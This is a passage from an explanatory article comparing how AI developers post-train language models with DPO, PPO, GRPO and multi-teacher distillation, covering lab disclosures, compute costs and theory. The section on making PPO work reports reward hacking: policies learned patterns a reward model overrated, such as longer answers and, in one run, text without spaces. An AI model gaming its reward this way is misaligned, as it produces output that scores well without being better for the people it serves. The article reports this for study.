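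A recipe also seldom includes a fair test of the alternatives. *Tülu 3* discloses more than most, but its tests were still uneven. In the first round, Lambert and colleagues tested six settings of length-normalised DPO, two of PPO, two of SimPO and one of ordinary DPO. The best PPO run averaged 55.5, above ordinary DPO at 55.2 and below the best length-normalised run at 57.3. Length-normalised DPO may have scored higher than PPO as much because more settings were tried as because it is the better method.

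In a later and more careful comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it. They write that more computation or tuning might well have raised PPO's score, and that they chose DPO for the preference stage because it required fewer resources.

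## What frontier laboratories disclose about their methods

Frontier laboratories publish less about their training than Ai2 does. Some of their documents name the training algorithm, but others mention only "reinforcement learning", which could mean PPO, GRPO or an unpublished method and doesn't rule out an extra round of DPO. Where a laboratory gives no details, outsiders infer its method from what comparable developers do. For example, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) says that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but it cites no document from a closed laboratory.

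### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had trained InstructGPT with PPO and gave the batch sizes, penalty strengths and label counts. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it wrote that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but declined to describe the training method, citing competition and safety. A chart of the fine-tuned model's calibration in that report is labelled "model=ppo", which suggests that OpenAI used PPO again.

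OpenAI discloses only that it trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. It did not name an algorithm in the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for o1 in 2024 or GPT-5 in 2025. It released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but wrote only that the training resembled that of its earlier model o3, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the post-training.

In December 2024, OpenAI also began selling DPO as a service called "preference fine-tuning", in which customers uploaded preference pairs and OpenAI ran DPO on a copy of GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore had working DPO code and considered the method useful for adjusting things like tone and style. The service is not evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o itself, because a customer with preference pairs and no reward model has a different problem from a laboratory that already runs reinforcement learning at scale.

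Anthropic's early papers were about as detailed as OpenAI's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training a reward model on human comparisons and then training the assistant with PPO. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* described having a language model choose the less harmful of two answers using written principles. Anthropic used these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, whereas Zephyr's developers later used machine-made comparisons directly in DPO. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits among Anthropic's techniques, but does not name the algorithm.

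Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) similarly mentions supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Google is more specific about Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. For Gemma 3 (2025), it names three of its own methods: BOND, which trains a policy to imitate the best of several answers it has sampled; WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models; and WARP, which averages the weights of several policies. Google may well use the same methods for Gemini, but that is an inference.

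xAI's model card for Grok 4 (2025) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, from verifiable rewards and from grading by other models, together with supervised fine-tuning. At the launch, xAI added that it had run reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, at a scale comparable to pretraining. These statements cover the sources of reward and the amount of computation. They leave open which algorithm turned the rewards into updates.

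All four laboratories have therefore documented that they use reinforcement learning. The evidence for PPO in particular is much older and consists of two papers from 2022 and a chart label from 2023. The belief that these laboratories avoid DPO is based mostly on the fact that they don't mention it, but a document that doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm could just as easily leave out a short DPO stage.

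### Meta's three recipes

Meta has disclosed more, and its method changed with each generation. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the first four versions of the chat model used only rejection sampling, which is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n sampling selects. For the last version, Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling. Lambert and Timbers simplify this history in their summary, which has both methods in every round.

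Meta replaced PPO with DPO in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on human preferences, sampled answers to each prompt (typically 10 to 30), kept the one the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on the kept answers, and then ran DPO. It did this at every model size up to 405 billion parameters, almost six times the size of Tülu 2 70B.

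The Llama team chose DPO after also trying on-policy algorithms such as PPO. It found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on a benchmark for following precise instructions. Meta did not publish the scores behind this comparison, so others cannot examine the result.

Meta's DPO also differed from Zephyr's. Meta still trained a reward model, but only to filter answers. It prioritized the newest preference pairs, whose answers came from the best models of the previous rounds, so the data stayed fairly close to the policy in training. It also excluded from the loss formatting tokens that occur in both the chosen and the rejected answer, because DPO would try to raise and lower the probability of the same token at once. Meta suspected that this caused repeated endings and answers that broke off abruptly. Finally, it added a supervised term on the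 chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that answer from becoming less probable as the gap to the rejected one grew.

With Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta made online reinforcement learning central to its post-training. The sequence was light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, and then light DPO, according to Meta. The company had found that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO could over-constrain a model and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore dropped more than half of its supervised examples as too easy, and kept DPO for corner cases in answer quality. Ai2 had used the opposite order for Tülu 3, with DPO preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

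### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the move to specialists

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also began with DPO, which it used with supervised fine-tuning to train its first general chat models in January 2024. A month later it published GRPO, and Lambert and Timbers list supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as the recipe for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. So DeepSeek gave up DPO before its reasoning model R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning famous.

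R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the base model, which produced R1-Zero, a model that reasoned at length without supervised fine-tuning. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of reasoning examples and then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It sampled answers from the resulting model, fine-tuned again on the good ones, and finished with more reinforcement learning. In this last stage it used human preferences, through reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning now served mainly to prepare for reinforcement learning and to refine its results.

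With this approach, it is hard to train a single model in mathematics, coding, web search and polite conversation, because training on one task can undo progress on another. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one general model on their answers, and then ran GRPO on a mixture of all the tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it used more than ten specialists and combined them with a newer method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the general model generates its own answers and learns from the specialists' feedback on each token.

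The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Some other developers soon adopted it. Lambert and Timbers surveyed the recipes up to June 2026, before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July.

| Model (all 2026) | Developer | Specialist models | How one model acquires all the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January | Moonshot AI | None listed | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
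| MiMo-V2-Flash, January | Xiaomi | About 6 | On-policy distillation |
| GLM-5, February | Z.ai | None listed | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agents, then general use, with distillation across stages |
| DeepSeek V4, April | DeepSeek | More than 10 | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | NVIDIA | More than 10 | On-policy distillation in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June | Microsoft | 3 | Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, then reinforcement learning |
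| Kimi K3, July | Moonshot AI | 9 | On-policy distillation |

Some of these entries rest on second-hand accounts. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine separate teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then distilled them into a single model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the adopters of multi-teacher distillation, while Lambert and Timbers class it as staged reinforcement learning. The disagreement may be about labels, because GLM-5's last stage includes distillation across stages.

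### How several teachers train one student

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the method and tests it against the alternatives. Several of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which developed the method. The procedure starts with a single model that has had broad supervised fine-tuning. Copies of this model become specialists, each trained by reinforcement learning in one domain with a reward suited to that domain, based for example on known answers for mathematics or test suites for software. Teams can train the specialists in parallel, and if one run fails, the others can continue. Another copy of the starting model becomes the student.

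In each step of the final stage, the student generates answers to a batch of prompts from all domains. A router sends each answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist computes the probability it would have given to each token, in one pass and without generating its own answer. The update then raises the student's probability for tokens to which the specialist gave a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it for the others.

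The quantity that the student minimises is the KL divergence between its own distribution and the teacher's, averaged over the text that the student writes. In RLHF such a divergence holds the policy close to an older model. Here the second model is better at the task, and moving towards it is the whole aim. In practice, a developer can put the difference in log-probability where PPO or GRPO would put the advantage:

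$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the student answers the question about the moon and begins to blame the earth's shadow. If the student gives the token "shadow" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is $\log 0.1$, or about -2.3, and the update makes that token less likely in that position. If the student then gives the first token of a correct phrase a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about 0.47. GRPO with a single reward per answer would give every token the same advantage, but distillation can discourage the one wrong word in an otherwise good explanation, without a preference pair, reward model or value model.

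*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the change from GRPO as a single line of code. Ma and colleagues also measured almost no added wall-clock time when they ran each teacher as a separate service that processed finished answers while the student was still generating others.

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. The formula above uses only the token that the student chose. Ma and colleagues also tried comparing the two models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, and this worked about as well. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training used the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary to compute the divergence more faithfully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice with fewer teachers, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and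 the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

Distillation can be combined with rewards. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi adds a weighted GRPO-type advantage to the teacher's signal by default, so a correct answer earns extra credit even where the teacher would have written something else. This gives the student a way to surpass its teachers.

### How well the merging works

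Ma and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They trained one specialist per domain with GRPO and scaled the scores in each domain so that the starting model gets 0 and the specialist gets 1. The last column below averages the three domains and includes two benchmarks missing from the table, one for mathematics and one for instruction following.

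| Method | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for the domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| One reinforcement learning run on all domains | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
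| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.328 |

On-policy distillation came closest to the specialists, but its lead over the single mixed run is uncertain. More than half of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the distilled model solved eight more tasks out of 500 (50.4% against 48.8%). Ma and colleagues ran that benchmark once per model. They stress that the distilled model learned from far fewer examples than the mixed run, matching its teacher at following instructions after about 25,000 samples. But the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning on roughly 150,000 sequences or more, so only the last stage needed fewer examples.

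Later work narrows the gap further. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned ordinary distillation, which uses fixed answers, matches the on-policy method, and that merging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gains. At least one large project has chosen weight merging: *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models unrelated to Moonshot's. Its developers trained separate specialists for their 375-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, merged the weights, and finished with some supervised fine-tuning.

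For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi published scores before and after distillation on twelve benchmarks. The student matched or beat the best available teacher on eight of them. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, it rose from 89.3 to 94.1, against the teacher's 93.9. It fell furthest short of the teacher on BrowseComp, which tests searches for obscure facts on the web, where it rose from 42.5 to 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Ma and colleagues report only the results for tasks with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves out the two largest shortfalls.

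The method also depends on teachers that resemble the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model that was not one of the copies. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6, below its starting score. With the version that uses the 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the score dropped to 0.4. The stronger teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student mostly learned what to avoid.

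NVIDIA encountered the same problem at full scale. In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert reads a passage in which NVIDIA reports that it could not simply combine teachers from substantially different training pipelines. It had developed the teachers and the student for Nemotron 3 Ultra in parallel, on different supervised data, and they had learned to reason differently. NVIDIA ran the distillation in two rounds because some teachers were easier to integrate after others. To protect skills for which it had no specialist teacher, it used an earlier version of the student as the teacher, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

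Choosing the correct teacher for each prompt is not enough either. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), a student model with 3 billion parameters recovered some specialists' skills much better than others, even though every prompt had the right domain label. One cause is that the loss is summed over tokens, so a domain with long answers takes a larger share of the training than its share of the prompts.

### What happened to DPO

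Timbers, who had worked with Lambert on Olmo 3 at Ai2, said in the same episode that from R1 onwards, DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes. Olmo 3 still used it, but he said "basically everyone else" had moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi's recipe illustrates his point. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, a strong language model grades each of the policy's answers against a written rubric and a reference answer, and the grade becomes the reward. Zephyr's developers had used such grades to build a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas Xiaomi grades new answers as the policy generates them during training.

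Timbers' observation covers developers who publish their recipes, and even among them it has exceptions. Meta announced its DPO stage for Llama 4 three months after R1, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used a variant of DPO later in 2025. Lambert recalls that NVIDIA used DPO for its smaller Nemotron models but guesses that it did not for Nemotron 3 Ultra. When Timbers suggested that the largest laboratories don't need synthetic preference pairs like those in Olmo 3, Lambert added that perhaps "they don't tell us".

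These disclosures show that whether a developer releases its weights is a poor guide to its method, contrary to the usual picture of "open DPO, closed PPO". DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and NVIDIA all publish weights, and reinforcement learning is central to their recent models. Meta also published weights, and used DPO for the largest model it released. By 2025, the developers still giving DPO a major role were mostly small teams or teams training small models, such as Ai2, Hugging Face and Liquid AI.

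PPO has become uncommon in training recipes that specify their algorithm. Ai2 still used it for the last stage of Tülu 3 in 2024, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi report using GRPO. Even the parts of PPO that GRPO kept may have little effect. Ma and colleagues trained their specialists with a form of GRPO that uses each batch of answers for one update and then discards it. The current policy is therefore the same as the one that wrote the answers, so the probability ratio is 1 and PPO's clipping has no effect.

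Moonshot went further from PPO, and in doing so returned to the mathematics behind DPO. For *Kimi K2* (2025), it trained the model in a joint reinforcement learning stage on real and simulated environments. The loss starts from the equation in DPO's derivation that recovers an answer's reward from the optimal policy. DPO cancels the term that depends only on the prompt, whereas Moonshot samples a group of answers and estimates that term by their mean reward $\bar r(x)$. For each answer it then minimises

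$$\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and the loss pulls the correct answer's log-ratio towards $0.75/\tau$ and the others' towards $-0.25/\tau$. Like DPO, this is a regression on log-ratios with no value model. Like PPO, it learns from rewards for answers that the model has just written.

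## What each method costs, and how practitioners explain their choice

Ai2 said it used DPO in Tülu 3 because it takes fewer resources than PPO, and Meta gave this as one of its reasons for using DPO in Llama 3. PPO keeps more models in memory than DPO and spends time generating answers during training. In 2023, many groups also struggled to make PPO work at all.

### Memory

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software system for RLHF, notes that a frozen model needs graphics processor (GPU) memory only for its parameters, while a model being trained also needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's records. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient takes another 2, and the Adam optimiser adds 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. That makes 16 bytes per parameter for a trained model, compared with 2 for a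 frozen one. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB if it is trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |

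These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a training step stores to compute gradients. PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and the value model accounts for 128 of the 144 extra gigabytes. GRPO drops that model, which removes most of the difference.

The totals also apply only when all the models are the same size. Sheng and colleagues mention that a policy with 7 billion parameters can be paired with a value model and a reward model of 70 billion each. At the same rates of memory per parameter, PPO would then need 1,386 GB, compared with 126 GB for DPO on the same policy.

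A developer using DPO can save a little more memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them, and removing the model from memory. This works because the reference model never changes and the training answers are fixed. Lambert recommends this method in his lecture on DPO and puts the saving at about 50% of peak memory, but in the example above it saves 16 GB out of 144, or 11%, because the policy's gradients and optimiser records use most of the memory.

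Caching halves memory use only if the policy takes up about as much memory as the reference. This is the case with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the policy's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If those matrices have 40 million parameters, the policy takes 16.6 GB and a separate reference takes 16 GB, so caching cuts the total from 32.6 GB to 16.6 GB. But a developer who uses LoRA can often avoid the second copy without caching, because switching off the added matrices restores the original model.

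PPO and GRPO can't use such a cache because they score new answers at every step. They can drop the reference model only if they also drop the KL penalty, which many developers now do when rewards are verifiable. In *Q&A 3*, a later session of his course, Lambert calls "quiet omission" of the penalty the default at the frontier, although DeepSeek kept it for R1. GRPO with a verifiable reward and no penalty needs 128 GB for the models, the same as DPO with a cache, so DPO no longer has an advantage in model memory over this setup on tasks with checkable answers.

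Developers can also use less GPU memory by accepting slower training. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a script that runs PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 A100 GPUs, which hold at most 1,280 GB in total. Four models of that size need 2,520 GB by the arithmetic above, so the script moves the optimiser's records and the frozen models to the host machines' ordinary memory, which is slower to reach.

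### Time spent generating answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the policy. The reference, reward and value models then each process the finished answer in one pass. DPO needs no generation during training.

Hu and colleagues timed PPO on Llama 2 models in their own system, OpenRLHF, and in an older one, DeepSpeed-Chat, which they had tuned for the comparison. The table gives the time for 1,024 prompts and the share spent on generation. The smallest model ran on 16 GPUs and the others on 32.

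| Model size | DeepSpeed-Chat, total | Generation | OpenRLHF, total | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 855 s | 69% | 471 s | 56% |
| 13B | 1,529 s | 75% | 609 s | 61% |
| 34B | 3,635 s | 48% | 1,526 s | 47% |
| 70B | 10,407 s | 33% | 4,489 s | 50% |

In a separate profile of the 7B model, they found that generation took 80% of the time. *RLHFSpec* (2025), which proposes a faster way to generate answers, reports more than 68.4%. Sheng and colleagues report 58.9% for their system, but that figure includes the policy's gradient steps, so generation alone took less.

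The percentage for PPO depends heavily on the software. OpenRLHF was about twice as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat with the same algorithm, and Sheng and colleagues measured throughput between 1.5 and 20.6 times that of earlier systems. Reports differ even on the share of time spent copying new weights to the GPUs that generate answers. A 70-billion-parameter model requires moving 140 GB in every round. Sheng and colleagues say this can take up to 36.4% of the time when training and generation run on different GPUs, while Hu and colleagues measured 2.5%.

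Reasoning models have made generation harder to run efficiently. Their answers vary widely in length, so GPUs that finish short answers sit idle until the longest ones are done. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes the resulting low hardware use.

In OpenRLHF, PPO's gradient steps took 29 to 40% of the total time. A method that needed only those steps would finish in roughly a third of the time if it trained on as many answers. In practice, DPO often trains on far fewer. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models with both methods. Each PPO run generated a million summaries and used each one for four updates, while each DPO run went once through 92,858 pairs. PPO's gradient steps processed about 4 million summaries and DPO's about 186,000, less than a twentieth as many. The researchers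 chose these settings, and neither algorithm requires them.

The cost of running DPO also excludes whatever someone else spent on the preference data. UltraFeedback's answers and grades are free to download, while the Llama team had to sample and score new answers before each round of DPO. New pairs can still be cheap to make. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe delta learning, in which a small model writes the chosen answer and an even smaller one writes the rejected answer, so no judge is needed to rank them.

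Researchers tested whether answers from smaller models could improve Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 76.0% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score to 70.3%, and answers from a 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and the 1-billion-parameter model's as rejected raised the score from 76.0% to 81.5%. Neither small model was better at these problems than the model in training, so a developer can produce useful pairs without access to a stronger model.

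### Making PPO work in 2023 and 2024

PPO gained its reputation for instability while open developers were choosing a method. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues) appeared in July 2023, two months after the DPO paper. It reports that RLHF training often fails repeatedly, and that the huge cost of trial and error discourages researchers from attempting it.

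Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With a plain version of PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss looked normal, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model overrated. Its answers grew longer, and it assigned very high probability to its own wording. Because the reward and loss curves did not reveal the problem, Zheng and colleagues recommended also tracking answer length, the probability the policy assigns to its wording, and the KL divergence from the SFT model.

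They then tested many of the adjustments that reinforcement learning researchers use. Rescaling the rewards made little difference. Normalising and clipping them steadied training for a while, but longer runs still risked the same collapse. Of the policy constraints, only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are) kept training stable for long. OpenAI had already used a KL penalty in InstructGPT, so part of the difficulty was knowing which details of a published recipe were essential.

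Others tried to write those details down. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) set out to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF code from 2019 and give a checklist. Huang and colleagues then reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details. For example, many programs use the same token to pad short texts and to mark the end of an answer. Training then ignores the end marker along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop. Another common feature, dropout, randomly disables parts of a network during training. This changes a token's probability from one pass to the next, which corrupts the ratio that PPO's clipping depends on.

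Huang and colleagues got better results with PPO than its reputation suggests. They used a single learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes, with four random seeds per size. Larger models won more often against human-written summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. However, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards than the other runs at that size, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to write sentences without spaces.

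Only six of the first 25 details on the list concern PPO itself. Most of the others deal with preparing text and training the reward model, and some, such as the padding token, can also spoil a DPO run. So these studies support the claim that a PPO pipeline had more places where a mistake could go unnoticed, and that its reward curve could mask one, but not the broader claim that PPO is unstable. The Tülu 3 experiments showed that DPO also depended strongly on its settings, but a developer could try another setting much more cheaply than with PPO.

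### Libraries and hosted training

Open libraries have since taken over much of this work. OpenRLHF includes measures to stabilise PPO, such as starting the value model from the reward model's weights and holding the policy fixed at first while the value model learns. Sheng and colleagues released their system as verl, which lets users write a new RLHF algorithm in a few lines without programming the communication between GPUs. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* describes both libraries as actively maintained and recommends OpenRLHF to beginners for its shorter code. It adds that large-scale reinforcement learning remains difficult.

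Large runs cause trouble with DPO too. In their account of preference tuning for Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert warn that at larger scale "every random problem that can hit will". Their fixes included changing the settings for communication between GPUs and for splitting the model across them, both unrelated to the choice between DPO and PPO.

Hosted services go further than libraries by also running the GPUs. On the Interconnects podcast in mid-2026, Lambert named two, Tinker and Fireworks. He said the coding-tool company Cursor had used Fireworks for a training run, and that fast transfer of new weights helped Cursor scale up generation, though he didn't know all the details. Timbers thought services like Tinker made more sense for academics and new laboratories than renting thousands of networked GPUs that might stand idle. But he said fine-tuning services in general had not really taken off,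 while Lambert thought Tinker was doing better than most people had expected. Their conversation is evidence that such services have serious users, but neither gave prices or customer numbers, so it is unclear how many small teams now use reinforcement learning because of them.

The software barrier is clearly lower than in 2023, but money is still an obstacle. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert tells companies that want to train on their own data to assume any meaningful effort will cost "at least millions or tens of millions".

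### Cleaning up after many teachers

If reinforcement learning has become easier, cost alone does not explain why Ai2 kept DPO in Olmo 3 in late 2025. Lambert and Timbers helped build that model, so they can speak with authority about Ai2's decisions, but they see closed laboratories from outside. Timbers once worked at DeepMind, though in a group known for its poker algorithms, which he joined to study game theory.

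Lambert explains the choice mainly by distillation. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 largely on answers from other developers' models, mostly Qwen and DeepSeek. These answers are quite different from what the base model would have written, and he thinks imitating them leaves the model with small flaws that DPO corrects. A frontier laboratory can generate more of its fine-tuning data with its own models, so it has fewer of these flaws to correct. In his lecture he concludes that DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

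Lambert presents these ideas as hypotheses, and the evidence for them is indirect. Geng and Lambert describe one SFT model that scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it. The benefit of DPO therefore depends on the model it starts from, as Lambert's explanation requires. But they give no scores and don't say how the two models differed. A direct test would apply the same DPO stage to two versions of one model, one fine-tuned on answers from many teachers and the other on its own best answers.

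Llama 3 is hard to reconcile with this view. Meta fine-tuned it largely on filtered answers from its own models, which resembles the cleaner process Lambert has in mind, and still found DPO useful. NVIDIA, which had plenty of engineers and GPUs, also combined DPO with a related loss in an offline stage of Nemotron 3 (December 2025), according to Lambert's lecture. DPO can evidently help well-funded developers too, at least at some stages and model sizes.

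### The size of the organisation

Lambert and Timbers also link a recipe's complexity to the number of people available to work on it. Lambert says that Olmo 3 was close to the limit of what Ai2 could organise, and that in modern post-training "you really are wrangling an org chart". When Ai2 set out to match Llama 3's post-training with Tülu 3, it couldn't expand its teams in the same way, so it settled on three clear stages. A larger laboratory can give each specialist model to a separate team and merge the results later.

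This is first-hand testimony about Ai2. Lambert concedes that technical papers never state how an organisation's structure shaped the recipe, so the explanation remains a guess for other developers. It also explains less about DPO than it seems to, because a small team needs a simple recipe but can have one without DPO. The two men call the approach that Microsoft's new team chose for MAI-Thinking-1 conservative, and their summary of it has no DPO stage.

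Lambert's remark about timing helps explain why Ai2's simple recipe included DPO. After DeepSeek released R1, Ai2 could have rebuilt its process around reinforcement learning, but it added reasoning to its existing three stages instead, which Lambert calls an easier task with a lower ceiling. He isn't sure that a recipe led by reinforcement learning would have helped models as small as Olmo 3's. The decision was partly habit, but starting again would also have taken a small organisation time for an uncertain gain.

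### Fashion

Timbers suspects that some changes in leading recipes reflect fashion more than the results of a full set of ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe and keep the rest the same. His example is Nemotron 3 Super, for which NVIDIA ran a traditional RLHF stage after several rounds of other reinforcement learning. Such stages had gone out of style, but he recalls that this one brought "pretty massive gains". This is evidence that developers may undervalue human preferences, but it is weak evidence about DPO because the stage used reinforcement learning.

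In another example from Timbers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated answers are, during reinforcement learning. As he remembers the two reports, one recommends lowering it and the other raising it. Both models turned out well, so a model's success is weak evidence for any single choice in its recipe, including the choice to leave out DPO.

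Lambert adds a social reason. He expects people who use DPO to "be looked down upon", and he thinks that DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers would work but is "intellectually less appealing" to researchers. He worked on several of the best-known DPO models, so he has a reason to defend the method. His complaint about its low status is therefore less persuasive, though his admission that it doesn't lead to the best models is more credible.

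Fashion is also the hardest of these explanations to test from outside. A laboratory would publish the same list of training stages whether it dropped DPO after careful private experiments or because everyone else had. Lambert himself warns that recipes that look different on paper may be more similar in practice, because each developer decides what to describe.

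## What theory predicts about DPO and reward-based RL

Published recipes show which method developers chose, but seldom whether they had a good technical reason for choosing it. Mathematical analysis can help answer this by identifying when DPO should produce a different model from RLHF with a separate reward model.

### When the two methods agree

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO and reward-based RL both reach the best possible policy under ideal conditions. The judges' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model must be able to represent the judges' hidden reward, and the policy must be able to represent the optimal policy for that reward. Training must find the exact minimum of each loss, and the preference data must be unlimited and cover every answer that matters.

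The two methods can agree under weaker conditions, even if both are wrong. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF have the same solution on any dataset, however small, if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and the policy class contains DPO's best solution. DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the reward rewritten in terms of its optimal policy, so DPO reaches that solution without training a separate reward model first.

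This theorem doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true, so a failure of that model can lead DPO and RLHF to the same mistake. Suppose three judges rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The closest Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so both methods leave the reference model unchanged. Swamy and colleagues note that pooled judgements from many people often contain such cycles, and suggest replacing the reward model with one that compares two answers directly.

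### Answers missing from the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three possible answers to show how the methods can diverge. The dataset contains a single pair, with $y_1$ chosen and $y_2$ rejected. The reference model produces each of these half the time and never produces $y_3$.

| Model | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
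| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy from RLHF with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ a probability of $a$ and $y_2$ a probability of $b$, the DPO loss on this pair is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

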